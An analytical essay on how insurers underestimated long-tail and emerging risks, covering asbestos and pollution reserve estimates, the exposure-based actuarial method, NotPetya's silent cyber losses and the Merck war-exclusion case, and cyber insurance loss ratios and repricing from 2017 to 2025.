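Altonji (2010), in *Asbestos and Pollution*, attributed the 2009 increase to "stubbornly high" annual losses, a shift away from product claims, a larger share of mesothelioma cases and weaker effects from legal reforms. By 2012, AM Best was basing its estimate mostly on the yearly totals. Claims Journal reported that insurers were still adding about $2 billion of asbestos losses a year and that AM Best saw no end to these losses. The agency therefore raised its estimate by $10 billion, equal to roughly five more years of losses at that rate. It added another $15 billion in 2016, or roughly seven more years of losses at the $2.1 billion a year that Insurance Journal reported.

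Today's $100 billion figure is also an estimate, but insurers have already paid more than each of the first three asbestos estimates. In its December 2025 *Best's Special Report*, AM Best counts $14.5 billion of the total as reserves and about $3 billion as losses for which insurers have not yet set money aside. Insurers had paid the remaining amount, about $82.5 billion, by the end of 2024.

Other forecasters did no better. In 2001 the consulting firm Tillinghast-Towers Perrin expected US insurers to pay $55 billion to $65 billion, as Insurance Journal (2001) reported, and Milliman's actuaries expected $70 billion. The three estimates were within $15 billion of each other, but their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy because the forecasters were probably all working from much the same claims data.

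### Why past claims were a poor guide

Actuaries usually estimate the final cost of a group of policies from how claims on older policies grew. If older policies had produced 60% of their eventual claims by the end of their third year, a newer group with 300 claims at that age should end up with about 500. This works for car insurance because the age of a policy largely determines what share of its claims have arrived.

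Multiplying a policy's claims to date by a growth factor does not work for asbestos. A policy sold in 1955 might produce no asbestos claims for twenty years, and until then the method would estimate its asbestos losses at zero. When the claims came, they reached policies of every age in the same few years, because they depended on court rulings and on how many people decided to sue. Actuaries also had no earlier generation of asbestos policies with a complete claims history to use as a guide.

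Projecting the yearly number of claims worked no better. No one keeps a single register of asbestos claims, so the figures below come from several sources. The Center for Claims Resolution settled claims for a group of about twenty defendants, and the Manville Trust pays people harmed by Johns-Manville's products. The center's figures come from Insurance Journal's *New Classes of Megatort Claims Seen Confronting Industry* (2000), the trust's from the American Academy of Actuaries, and the 2001 figure from Tillinghast.

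| Period | Claims per year | Filed with or against |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | more than 20,000 | Center for Claims Resolution |
| 1998–1999 | about 60,000 | Center for Claims Resolution |
| Year to mid-2001 | 50,000 to 60,000 | some individual defendants |
| 2003 | more than 100,000 | Manville Trust |
| 2004–2005 | far fewer | Manville Trust |

An actuary who projected the steady claim numbers of the early 1990s forward would have expected about a third of the claims that arrived in 1999. If the actuary had then assumed that claims would triple again over the next six or seven years, the forecast would have been about 180,000 a year by 2005, but filings at the Manville Trust had fallen sharply by then.

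Part of the error came from undercounting the people exposed. The Manville Trust's first study assumed 18 to 20 million workers, but according to Milliman the trust later put the figure above 80 million. The behaviour of claimants and lawyers also affected the totals. When a company goes bankrupt, the court sets a deadline for claims against it, and lawyers preparing those claims discover other companies to sue. The Center for Claims Resolution settled claims in bulk to save time, which some people thought had encouraged lawyers to file weak ones. Claims to the Manville Trust peaked in 2003 because of a deadline to claim under its old, more generous rules. The American Academy of Actuaries warned against simple extrapolation because several such causes could be moving the totals at once.

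### The exposure-based method

Cross and Doucette (1994), in *Measurement of Asbestos Bodily Injury Liabilities*, set out an alternative. They were actuaries at Tillinghast, and they began with the companies facing the lawsuits and worked towards the insurer's policies:

1. Choose a sample of policyholders. Plaintiffs had sued well over 1,000 companies, but Cross and Doucette expected fewer than 50 of them to account for more than 80% of the liabilities. An insurer could therefore look up the terms of each policy it had sold to the companies that mattered most. They sorted defendants into five tiers according to their involvement with asbestos.
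2. For each company in the sample, forecast the number of future claims, the average payment and the legal costs. This gives the company's total cost, whoever ends up paying it.
3. Divide that cost among the policy years that must respond, under whichever trigger the courts or the parties have settled on. This usually means 15 years or more.
4. Compare each year's share with the policy the insurer sold for that year: the point at which it begins to pay, its limit, and the insurer's percentage if several insurers shared it.
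5. Repeat the calculation with different assumptions about claims and costs, to obtain a range.
6. Use the results for each tier to estimate the cost of policyholders outside the sample.

Suppose a manufacturer's claims will cost $100 million, spread evenly over twenty policy years, or $5 million a year. In each of five of those years, one insurer sold it a policy that pays up to $3 million of the year's costs above $4 million. The insurer owes $1 million for each of the five years, or $5 million in total. If the claims cost $200 million instead, each year's share is $10 million and the insurer owes the full $3 million five times, or $15 million. Doubling the manufacturer's costs has tripled the insurer's, although any further rise would cost the insurer nothing. If the claims cost only $75 million, each year's share is $3.75 million and the insurer owes nothing.

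The insurer's own payment record would not reveal any of this, because the insurer pays nothing until the costs reach its policies. An exposure-based analysis can reveal these costs earlier, which is its main advantage. By 2004, virtually all observers considered such an analysis necessary for insurers with large asbestos liabilities, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Analyzing Reserves* (2004).

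But the second step still requires a forecast of claims. In 1994 claimants were filing 2,000 to 2,500 claims a month, and Cross and Doucette expected that rate to last for at least several years and then decline. By 1998 the Center for Claims Resolution alone was receiving about twice as many.

Cross and Doucette also made no allowance for companies that nobody had yet sued over asbestos. In 1994 they doubted that one was necessary, since new defendants would probably reduce what the existing ones paid. They overlooked that a company sued for the first time brings insurance policies with no previous asbestos claims, so insurers as a whole can pay more even if each older defendant pays less. In their 1997 revision they dropped the argument and suggested estimating the allowance from the rate at which new defendants had appeared in the past. That would have been an improvement, although it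 brings back the extrapolation that the method was meant to avoid.

In the 1980s William Nicholson, a professor at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, predicted when mesothelioma cases would begin to fall, and actuaries built this decline into their models. Carrier Management (2015) reported that cases had instead risen well above the forecast, and that this gap was the main reason insurers added to their reserves. Mesothelioma should have been the easiest part of asbestos losses to predict, because exposure in earlier decades largely determines how many people develop it.

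### Superfund and pollution claims

In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste sites. Courts applied it to waste that companies had dumped before 1980, even when the dumping had been legal. A company could therefore owe money in 1990 for waste it dumped in 1960, and it would ask the insurer that covered its liability in 1960 to pay.

Insurers replied that their policies did not cover clean-up. Brown, Godown and Kappeler report in *Disclosure Requirements for Mass Torts* that in the early 1990s the US Securities and Exchange Commission noticed that many companies were reporting insignificant pollution liabilities because they expected their insurers to pay. The insurers maintained that they owed nothing, so both sets of accounts may have left out most of the expected cost.

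Outside estimates in the mid-1990s were very large. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Costs Rise For Defendants, Insurers* (2003) reports that people in the industry then considered pollution a "black hole". AM Best cut its estimate from $255 billion in March 1994 to $66 billion in January 1996. (The digitised paper by Brown and colleagues prints the earlier figure as $25.5 billion, apparently in error, since it calls $66 billion significantly less.) The rating agency Standard & Poor's comparable estimate was $85 billion.

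Brown and colleagues attribute the reduction to new forecasts of fewer sites on the government's priority list, a lower average cost per site, and lower legal expenses. Total cleanup cost is the number of sites times the average cost per site, so moderate errors in both can produce a very large error in the total. Halving both would by itself reduce $255 billion to about $64 billion.

Pollution losses continued to decline from 1999, and AM Best reduced its estimate again in 2009. Altonji explains that insurers had largely settled the biggest petrochemical cases and had bought back old policies, paying policyholders a lump sum to give up any further claims. According to Insurance Journal, AM Best thought in 2011 that a rise was unlikely in the medium term. It raised the estimate seven years later because, according to Intelligent Insurer's *US environmental losses rise to $46bn for P&C industry*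 (2018), some of the original sites had turned out to be more toxic than expected and clean-up and defence costs had increased. Yearly losses had also stayed at about $750 million, although AM Best had assumed they would fall.

The 1994 pollution estimate of $255 billion was the largest error in the series, at about five and a half times the present estimate. By contrast, the present asbestos estimate is two and a half times the 1997 one. Insurers had paid about $40.5 billion for pollution by the end of 2024, and Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025) puts that year's payments at $0.6 billion. At that rate, they would need more than 350 years to reach $255 billion. The underestimates of asbestos losses were therefore a poor guide to pollution losses.

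### Reserves in 2024 and the survival ratio

Asbestos losses have recently begun to rise again. US insurers' net asbestos losses rose nearly 29% in 2024, from $986 million to $1.27 billion, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence calculations reported in Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025). A year's losses are the payments made that year plus any change in reserves. In 2024 insurers paid $1.49 billion, slightly more than the $1.46 billion that PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gives for 2023, and their net reserves fell to $12.37 billion.

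AM Best's figures for 2024 are higher, with losses of $1.5 billion, payments of $1.8 billion and reserves of $14.5 billion. Dolsky (2018), in *Asbestos and environmental update*, notes that AM Best's totals include some old claims that insurers had transferred to other companies, while totals from insurers' regulatory filings omit them. This probably explains most of the gap.

Analysts often judge reserves by the survival ratio, which is reserves divided by a year's payments. It gives the number of years the reserves would last if payments stayed the same:

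S&P: $12.37 billion ÷ $1.49 billion = 8.3 years

AM Best: $14.5 billion ÷ $1.8 billion = 8.1 years

Dividing S&P's reserves by AM Best's payments would give just under seven years, but the two figures cover different sets of claims.

The ratio assumes that payments stay constant. S&P's $12.37 billion would run out in a little under seven years if payments grew by 5% a year, but would never run out if they shrank by 11% a year. The ratio also leaves out any money insurers add later. At the end of 2015, AM Best expected asbestos reserves to last about eight years. Nine years later, they were still expected to last about eight years because insurers had kept adding to them. Insurers held $23.2 billion at the end of 2009. Since then they have paid about $37.5 billion and still hold $14.5 billion, so the 2009 reserves were less than half of what they needed.

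The ratio can be misleading for a single company. Dolsky's figures for the ten insurers that paid most for asbestos in 2017 range from 1.6 to 23.3 years. An insurer that spends heavily to buy back old policies will have a low ratio that year, even though it has reduced its future claims. Brown and colleagues also criticize companies for aiming for a ratio similar to their competitors' instead of working out what they owed. If the whole industry has set aside too little, an insurer that matches the average has too little as well.

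AM Best's $100 billion estimate may soon be too low again. At the end of 2024, insurers had about $3 billion of that estimate left to recognise, which is two years of losses at the 2024 rate. Travelers, a large insurer, added $277 million to its asbestos reserves in the third quarter of 2025. S&P Global (2026) reports that in 2025 the main subsidiary of CNA, another large insurer, had higher costs than it expected on known asbestos and pollution accounts.

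## The NotPetya attack and silent cyber cover in property policies

NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, did most of its damage within hours, whereas asbestos claims took decades to reach insurers. About two years after the attack, insurers had a fairly stable estimate of the cost. Most of it fell on property policies, whose premiums generally included no charge for computer attacks.

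### How property policies came to cover malicious software

Some property policies cover only the causes of damage they list, such as fire and storm. An "all risks" policy covers physical loss or damage from any cause it does not exclude, so the insurer can owe money for a hazard it never considered. A new hazard stays covered until the policy excludes it.

The drug company Merck held 26 such policies for the year from June 2017. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's ruling on whether they covered NotPetya, quotes the main clauses. Property policies leave the term "physical damage" undefined, so it is often unclear whether corrupted data counts, according to Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in ‘Silent Cyber’ Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021). Merck's policies removed the doubt by including "destruction,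 distortion or corruption of any computer data". Another clause covered income lost when Merck's computers failed because of a malicious act directed at the company. The policies' one computer exclusion concerned the recognition of dates.

Analysts count Merck's loss as silent cyber, although these policies were not strictly silent, since they named the damage and, in one clause, its malicious cause. Claims Journal distinguishes "unintended" cover, where the wording neither grants nor excludes cyber losses, from "unpriced" cover, where the insurer accepts the risk but allocates no premium to it. Merck's cover looks closer to the unpriced kind, although nobody can confirm this without the insurers' pricing files.

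Policyholders see the matter differently. *The Noise About "Silent Cyber" Insurance Coverage* (2020), from Covington, the law firm that argued Merck's appeal, calls silent cyber "the insurance industry's term" for cover that traditional policies may provide. A company that buys insurance against all risks can reasonably argue that its policy covers cyber losses without naming them. This is a good argument about what the insurer owes, but it doesn't show that the insurer charged for the risk.

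Before 2017, computer attacks had caused very few insurance claims. *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 paper by the insurance data company Verisk, lists ten attacks between 1999 and 2007 that each cost the world economy at least $500 million. The largest, Mydoom, cost $38 billion. None of the ten caused a meaningful loss for the insurance industry as a whole, so premiums based on past claims would have included almost nothing for the risk of such attacks.

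Insurers nevertheless knew that the exposure existed. Moulder (2016) wrote to insurers' chief executives seven months before NotPetya. The letter, *Cyber underwriting risk*, reported on meetings between the industry and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers. Almost everyone the PRA met acknowledged that silent cover could produce large losses. Property underwriters recognised that an attack on major commercial or industrial targets could hit many policies at once. But few of them excluded cyber risk, and the PRA thought they had not yet worked out how to price or manage it.

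Insurers could have used an exclusion such as CL380, which was already common in marine insurance. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019) reports that energy insurers who used it told the PRA in a 2018 survey that their silent exposure was low. Competition probably explains much of the reluctance to use exclusions in other lines, since an underwriter who added one could lose the account to a competitor who included the cover at no extra charge. Insurers in the survey blamed difficult market conditions and pressure from brokers, along with a lack of data and expertise.

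### From a Ukrainian software update to Merck

Companies in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. By April 2017, intruders had broken into its developer's systems and hidden a backdoor (a secret means of access) in the software's updates. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically and installed the altered versions. Security software did not detect the backdoor because its messages looked like routine update checks.

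On 27 June the attackers used this access to release NotPetya. The program encrypted files, made the machines unusable and displayed a ransom demand, which some victims paid within hours. Bateman (2020), in *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance*, describes NotPetya as software for destroying data, despite the ransom demand, and says that Russian military intelligence released it.

NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. It eventually reached more than 40,000, and Merck said it disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer.

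Property insurers normally protect themselves by spreading their policies across many places, since a hurricane in Florida will not damage a factory in Germany. NotPetya travelled through company networks, so an insurer with clients on several continents could receive claims from all of them on the same day.

### What the attack cost insurers

Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of Verisk, estimates what large events cost the insurance industry. Within months of the attack, it forecast that insurers would pay $275 million of Merck's loss, according to Reuters' *Merck's Cyber Attack Could Cost Insurers $275M*. Its later figure for Merck was about $2 billion, more than seven times as much.

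The estimate for the whole event also rose. It was $2.7 billion when Tom Johansmeyer, co-head of PCS, discussed it in *Silent cyber in Petya loss shows need for dead cat trades*, an article on the reinsurance news site Artemis. Only a little over $300 million of that came from policies that named cyber risk. The estimate later reached just under $3.3 billion, about 90% of it silent. The main components in this table come from Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*, and the last row is calculated from them by subtraction.

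| Source of insured loss | PCS estimate |
|---|---|
| Merck's property policies | $1.75 billion |
| Merck's cyber policy | $250 million |
| Three other large losses | about $1 billion |
| All remaining losses | about $0.3 billion |

PCS appears to have built its total from individual claims, so the total depended heavily on a few companies. Johansmeyer called the $2.7 billion figure informal and attributed its latest increase to one of the larger accounts. The first forecast for Merck was close to the amount of its cyber policy, so PCS may have counted little or nothing under the property policies at that point. Most of the cost was lost income, which also takes longer to calculate than the price of new computers.

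The final figure for Merck is probably too high. PCS's figure for Merck's property policies is exactly their combined limit of $1.75 billion, which suggests that PCS counted the most they could pay. That limit applied above a deductible of $150 million, so Merck would have had to lose $1.9 billion to collect the full amount. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. On a loss of exactly $1.4 billion, the property insurers would owe $1.25 billion. Using that figure instead would reduce the total for the whole event to about $2.8 billion, of which about 88% would still be silent.

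The usual figure for NotPetya's total economic cost, $10 billion, also comes from PCS. It includes lost sales and replacement hardware, and about $7 billion of it was uninsured, according to Bateman. This figure is also rough. Verisk calls its collection of economic losses from cyber attacks anecdotal, and its figure for FedEx rose from $300 million to about $1 billion. FedEx's shareholders sued over the effects of the attack in 2019, and PCS warned that insurance for company directors might have to pay some of that loss.

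The economic damage from an attack is a poor guide to what insurers will pay. WannaCry, another malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, cost the economy about $4 billion but insurers only $50 million to $60 million. NotPetya hit larger companies, whose property policies covered lost income. Two of these companies accounted for more than 80% of NotPetya's insured loss. Verisk notes that without those two, NotPetya would have cost insurers about as much as a particularly bad hailstorm in one US state.

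### Merck, Mondelez and the war exclusion

Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. They replied that they reserved their rights, and in March 2018 they cited the policies' war exclusion. Merck sued them in August 2018, and most formally refused to pay later that month. Many insurers settled as the case went on. By the time of the appeal eight remained, disputing about $699 million of cover, just under 40% of Merck's total.

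Property policies almost always exclude war. Lloyd's underwriters introduced such exclusions for ships in the eighteenth century, and the phrase "hostile or warlike action" has appeared in them since the 1950s. The exclusion removes a risk that premiums do not cover. In an earlier case about Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces used in Vietnam, New Jersey judges explained that insurers base premiums on civilian accidents and have no reliable way to calculate the risks of war.

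Merck's policies excluded hostile or warlike action "in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Kroll, a security firm working for the insurers, concluded that people acting for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. The United States, Britain and five other governments had also publicly blamed Russia. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit the attack, but argued that "hostile" covered any government action showing ill will or a desire to harm. The wording partly supports this argument, because the clause applies in peacetime and uses "hostile" as an alternative to "warlike".

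Bateman points out, however, that the insurers' reading could remove cover for almost any attack by a state, including ordinary spying and data theft. Insurers had usually paid for well-known state attacks, such as North Korea's 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures, which suggests that they had not previously read the exclusion this way.

A trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021, holding that Merck could expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare because the insurers had known that cyber attacks were becoming more common and had not changed the wording. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division upheld the ruling in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on an accounting software company and its commercial customers did not qualify. An insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly.

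Earlier cases supported this result. One court had applied a war exclusion to a fire at a milk plant near Saigon because the flare that drifted onto the plant and burned it down had been dropped by an aircraft during military operations. Another had refused to apply one when hijackers destroyed a Pan American airliner. The New Jersey judges repeated a comment from the airliner case that insurers selling all-risks policies should have expected courts to read exclusions narrowly and "should have calculated their premiums accordingly". Asbestos insurers could at least argue that judges had changed the law after they sold their policies. Merck's insurers had a much weaker claim to surprise, since no court had extended a war exclusion to anything like NotPetya.

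The appeals court did not decide who had carried out the attack, and it declined to say which cyber attacks the exclusion might cover. The insurers appealed to the state's highest court, where trade groups again supported Merck in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023). Merck and its remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before that court ruled.

Mondelez, a food company that lost at least $100 million in the attack, sued its insurer Zurich over a similar exclusion. They settled in 2022 without a verdict and did not disclose the terms, so the final cost to insurers is not publicly known.

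### Whether insurers had mispriced the risk

NotPetya was not a large loss by the standards of property insurance. Johansmeyer wrote that PCS had recorded 57 natural and other property catastrophes of more than $1 billion each in the United States and Canada since the start of 2008, about five or six a year. Insurers could pay for NotPetya from ordinary resources, and the loss does not show that property premiums were too low overall.

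Most of the evidence of mispricing predates the attack. The PRA had found that property underwriters acknowledged the risk but had not developed a way to price it. Charging nothing for a risk implies that its probability is zero, and one attack is enough to disprove that. But we cannot tell from one attack what insurers should have charged. If Merck had a 1% chance each year of a loss costing its property insurers $1.25 billion, they needed $12.5 million a year from Merck to cover those claims alone. If the chance was 0.1%, they needed $1.25 million.

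The premium on an all-risks policy includes something for unforeseen causes, and in a good year that margin might well have paid for a few attacks. But an insurer could not have used it to work out how many of its policies one attack could affect, or how much capital it needed to hold.

Most insurers do not seem to have known this. Intelligent Insurer's *Stephen Catlin and regulator warn insurers on cyber risk exposure* (2017) reports that PwC surveyed 14 insurers and reinsurers in Britain, and only two (14%) had the data readily available to assess their silent exposure. Yet more than 70% thought that a cyber event could cost as much as an extreme natural catastrophe. When the PRA surveyed insurers in May 2018, nearly a year after NotPetya, their estimates of silent exposure in property and several other lines ranged from zero to the full policy limits. Sweeney thought that differences in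 what the insurers had sold explained some of this range, but that much of it probably came from different views of the risk.

In terms of the formula for expected insured loss, Merck's policies plainly covered the event, and Merck did not have to prove that anyone was legally responsible. The insurers' main errors were that they made no allowance for the hazard and did not measure how their exposure to it accumulated across policies.

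### What a wider attack could have cost

The insured loss would have been much larger if NotPetya had stopped production at ten companies with cover like Merck's instead of one or two. The published estimates measure different things, so it is hard to say how much a wider attack would have cost.

Bateman cites an insurance industry scenario called Bashe, in which a malicious program causes up to $193 billion in insured and uninsured losses worldwide, almost twenty times NotPetya's. Insurers would owe about $58 billion if they paid the same share as for NotPetya, about 30%, but less than $3 billion if they paid the same share as for WannaCry, about 1.4%. Two attacks seven weeks apart are too few to choose between these shares, so the scenario provides no useful estimate of silent losses.

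In 2021 the modelling company CyberCube, with AM Best and the broker Aon, estimated that US commercial property insurers should expect silent cyber losses of $12.5 billion once in a hundred years, excluding physical damage. Only $3 billion of this came from catastrophes, and the rest came from smaller losses. AM Best then tested 579 insurers against the full amount and found that 18 would fall at least one level on its measure of financial strength. This estimate is more useful than the Bashe figure because it concerns insured losses under property policies. But according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Property Insurers Could be Facing $12.5B in Hidden Cyber Losses* (2021), CyberCube based its sample on insurance for small businesses. The study may therefore miss the policies of very large companies, which accounted for most of NotPetya's insured losses in 2017.

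There is therefore no sound estimate of what a wider attack would have cost under the 2017 wordings. The CyberCube study does suggest that insurers were also exposed to steady losses from smaller attacks, which they may never have recorded as cyber losses. Several insurers told the PRA in 2018 that their claims staff struggled to identify such claims.

### The removal of silent cover

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2017) published its expectations for cyber risk eight days after the attack, but had proposed them the previous November. It expected insurers to reduce their unintended exposure, and suggested that they could charge for the risk and cover it explicitly, exclude it, or set a specific limit on it. An insurer could still include cyber cover at no extra premium if its board confirmed that the assessment of potential losses was comprehensive and the exposure was acceptable. Insurers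 also had to test how they would cope with losses severe enough to be expected only once in 200 years.

Progress was slow at first. In January 2019 Sweeney gave insurers until the middle of the year to produce plans, with dates, for reducing their silent exposure. Lloyd's went further that July, requiring every policy for damage to a customer's own property that began on or after 1 January 2020 to either include or exclude cyber cover (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd’s customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). Lloyd's extended the rule to liability insurance and reinsurance in stages, finishing in July 2021.

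A rule for the whole Lloyd's market meant that underwriters there could no longer win accounts by leaving cyber wording vague, which removed some of the competitive pressure that had kept exclusions out of property policies. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019) offered underwriters model wording, including a property clause that excluded cyber losses and an alternative endorsement. The pressure remained outside Lloyd's. Some US insurers adopted the association's exclusions, but Aon warned that doing so could make them uncompetitive, according to Claims Journal.

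Policies can change only at renewal, but most at Lloyd's changed quickly. By the end of 2022, 97.2% had a clause stating whether they covered cyber losses, according to Lloyd's *Cyber Underwriting* (2022). The figure followed four rounds in which underwriters confirmed their own compliance. It counts all policies equally, so the remaining 2.8% could include a few very large ones. Lloyd's required clear wording but not a separate charge, so a policy that expressly includes cyber cover could still be underpriced.

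The evidence elsewhere is weaker. Intelligent Insurer's *ILS fund managers concerned about ‘silent cyber’ exposure* (2022) reports a PCS survey of managers whose funds let investors take on insurance risk. Of these managers, 89% believed they still had silent cyber exposure, and many did not know where in their portfolios it was. The survey shows widespread concern but does not measure the exposure.

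Silent cyber was still an unresolved problem in June 2026. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) call it "a critical concern" in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements based partly on interviews with insurers and regulators. They note that uncertain wording can still lead insurers to misprice it. They also describe how exclusions from property policies left some companies without cover for physical damage from cyber attacks, and how insurers now sell that cover as a separate product. Because the separate product covers the risk explicitly, insurers have to decide what to charge for it.

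## Policies sold as cyber insurance

Cyber insurance explicitly covers the risk that property policies had covered silently. A typical policy pays for restoring data, for income lost while computers are down, for ransoms, and for lawsuits after a data breach. Insurers charge a separate premium for this cover and can change the premium, limit and wording at each yearly renewal. They also have to report what it costs them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, has collected figures on cyber policies since 2016.

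### Loss ratios from 2017 to 2025

The table's loss ratios for 2017 to 2021 come from the NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022). They are averages for the 20 largest insurance groups and include the cost of defending claims. The ratios for 2022 and 2023 come from Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update*, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). The later ratios cover the whole industry, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

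The premium growth figures cover only US-based insurers, and most come from the 2022 report and the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The last column shows those insurers' premiums divided by the number of policies in force.

| Year | Loss ratio | Growth in premiums | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | 12.9% | $730 |
| 2018 | 35.3% | 7.3% | $680 |
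| 2019 | 44.6% | 11.5% | $680 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | 21.7% | $690 |
| 2021 | 66.4% | 75.3% | $1,290 |
| 2022 | 45% | 50.5% | $1,860 |
| 2023 | 42% | −0.2% | $1,660 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | −2.3% | $1,620 |
| 2025 | 53% | 5.3% | $1,280 |

In 2017 and 2018 the loss ratio was below 40%, which Trout treats as a sign of overpricing. An observer in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that cyber insurance was too expensive, but by 2020 the ratio had nearly doubled.

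Results for individual insurers vary far more. In 2021 the top 20 groups' ratios ranged from −0.5% to 130.6%. Starr, one of the ten largest cyber insurers, had a ratio of 0.0% in 2023 and 96.3% in 2024.

### The ransomware losses and the repricing

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The NAIC attributes the higher loss ratios mainly to large ransomware claims, which included lost income as well as ransoms. Insurers had not yet reacted when these claims arrived, and the average cost of a policy rose by only 0.38% in 2020 (NAIC, 2021).

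Insurers raised prices sharply in 2021. Total premiums rose by 75% even though the number of policies fell by 6.8%, and by 2022 the average premium was 2.7 times its 2020 level. The loss ratio took longer to improve, because an insurer earns a premium gradually over the policy's year. In 2021 US insurers sold cyber policies for $4.8 billion in premiums but earned only $3.6 billion that year. The loss ratio fell by about 21 points in 2022. AIG, which had the worst ratio among the ten largest insurers of stand-alone cyber policies, went from 131.8% to 47.8% that year, according to Carrier Management (2023).

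Insurers also cut limits, often to between $1 million and $3 million, even for existing customers, and set lower limits (sublimits) for ransomware. If a company had paid $50,000 for a $5 million policy and renewed it at $90,000 for $3 million, its premium would have risen by 80%, but its rate on line (the premium divided by the limit) would have tripled, from 1% to 3%. The rise in average premiums therefore understates how much the price of cover increased.

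Underwriters began to examine the security of applicants and their suppliers more closely. Trout notes that some would not offer cover unless a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

The whole correction took about two renewals. Asbestos insurers had no such remedy for their old policies.

### The pandemic and the criminals' methods

Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the COVID-19 pandemic, and so counts them as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. Criminals exploited people's anxiety, faked official advice, and attacked companies whose staff had suddenly begun working from home. AM Best also links the surge to remote work, according to Reinsurance News.

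The other explanation is that ransomware gangs had found better ways to make money. The NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) describes "ransomware as a service", in which developers supply their software to other criminals, so attackers need less skill. It also calls the surge "post-COVID", so the regulators do not treat the two explanations as exclusive. Gangs also started stealing files before locking them, then threatening to publish them, which gave even companies with good backups a reason to pay. A group called Maze began publishing victims' files in November 2019, before the pandemic.

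If the pandemic caused the losses, cyber insurers had priced their risk soundly and suffered one freak event. But criminals may simply have become better at extortion. In that case they could improve again, and any price based on past claims could prove too low.

The loss ratio rose most in 2020, by 22 points, which fits Trout's account. But it had already risen nine points in 2019, about 30% of the total increase between 2018 and 2020, and the pandemic cannot explain that earlier rise. A one-year rise of nine points could be chance, so the later figures matter more.

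If the pandemic had been the only cause, the cost of claims should have fallen afterwards, but claims were as expensive in 2023 as at the height of the surge. Multiplying the loss ratio by the average premium gives a rough cost of claims per policy of about $300 in 2019, $640 in 2021 and $700 in 2023. (This assumes that the top 20 groups' ratio held for all insurers in the first two years.) The loss ratio fell because customers were paying more. The average premium in 2023 was still more than twice that of 2019, contrary to Trout's argument that loss ratios and premiums have both returned to their earlier levels. The NAIC also wrote in 2024 that the market had not returned to its pre-pandemic conditions.

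The pandemic probably accelerated a change already under way. Trout could reply that remote work also outlasted the pandemic and may explain some of the lasting cost. Either way, 2020 prices would have been too low for the years that followed. Claims of $640 on the 2020 average premium of $690 would have meant a loss ratio of about 93%, above Trout's own 90% threshold for underpricing or unexpectedly high claims.

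### The CrowdStrike outage and falling prices

In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, disabling many companies at once without any attack. Estimates of the insured loss ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Trout. That is between 3 and 10% of the nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums that insurers collected worldwide that year.

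US cyber insurance prices fell after the CrowdStrike outage. The NAIC reports that rates dropped by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024, and calls this the first quarterly decrease after seven years of increases. But AM Best counted the first quarter of 2026 as the eighth consecutive quarter of cuts, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), which would put the first cut in the spring of 2024, before the outage.

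US insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and over six times as many as in 2017, according to Hinton. The loss ratio has risen for two years in a row. AM Best's analyst Christopher Graham pointed out that prices rose immediately after the earlier ransomware surge, but this time they are falling faster as losses grow.

The average premium exaggerates the decline in 2025. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the largest share of policies are now endorsements, which add some cyber cover to another policy and tend to be cheap. The apparent growth in premiums that year is also misleading, as AM Best attributes it to one insurer, Beazley, moving business from an offshore company to the United States.

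The 53% for 2025 may still rise, because claims by outsiders against policyholders, such as lawsuits after a data breach, are up 30% and take longer to settle than a company's own losses. Cyber insurance has a short tail compared with asbestos, but the tail is getting longer. The hazard may also be changing again. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI systems able to find software flaws in large numbers will force insurers to charge more and exclude more from coverage.

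### Extreme losses that have not happened

Cyber insurers have not yet had to pay for a catastrophe, so their loss ratios are weak evidence that they have priced catastrophic risk well. Trout concludes that they have priced it fairly well, because neither the attacks of 2017 nor the CrowdStrike outage disrupted those ratios. But the cyber market's 32.4% ratio for 2017 includes little of the loss from NotPetya, which fell mostly on property policies.

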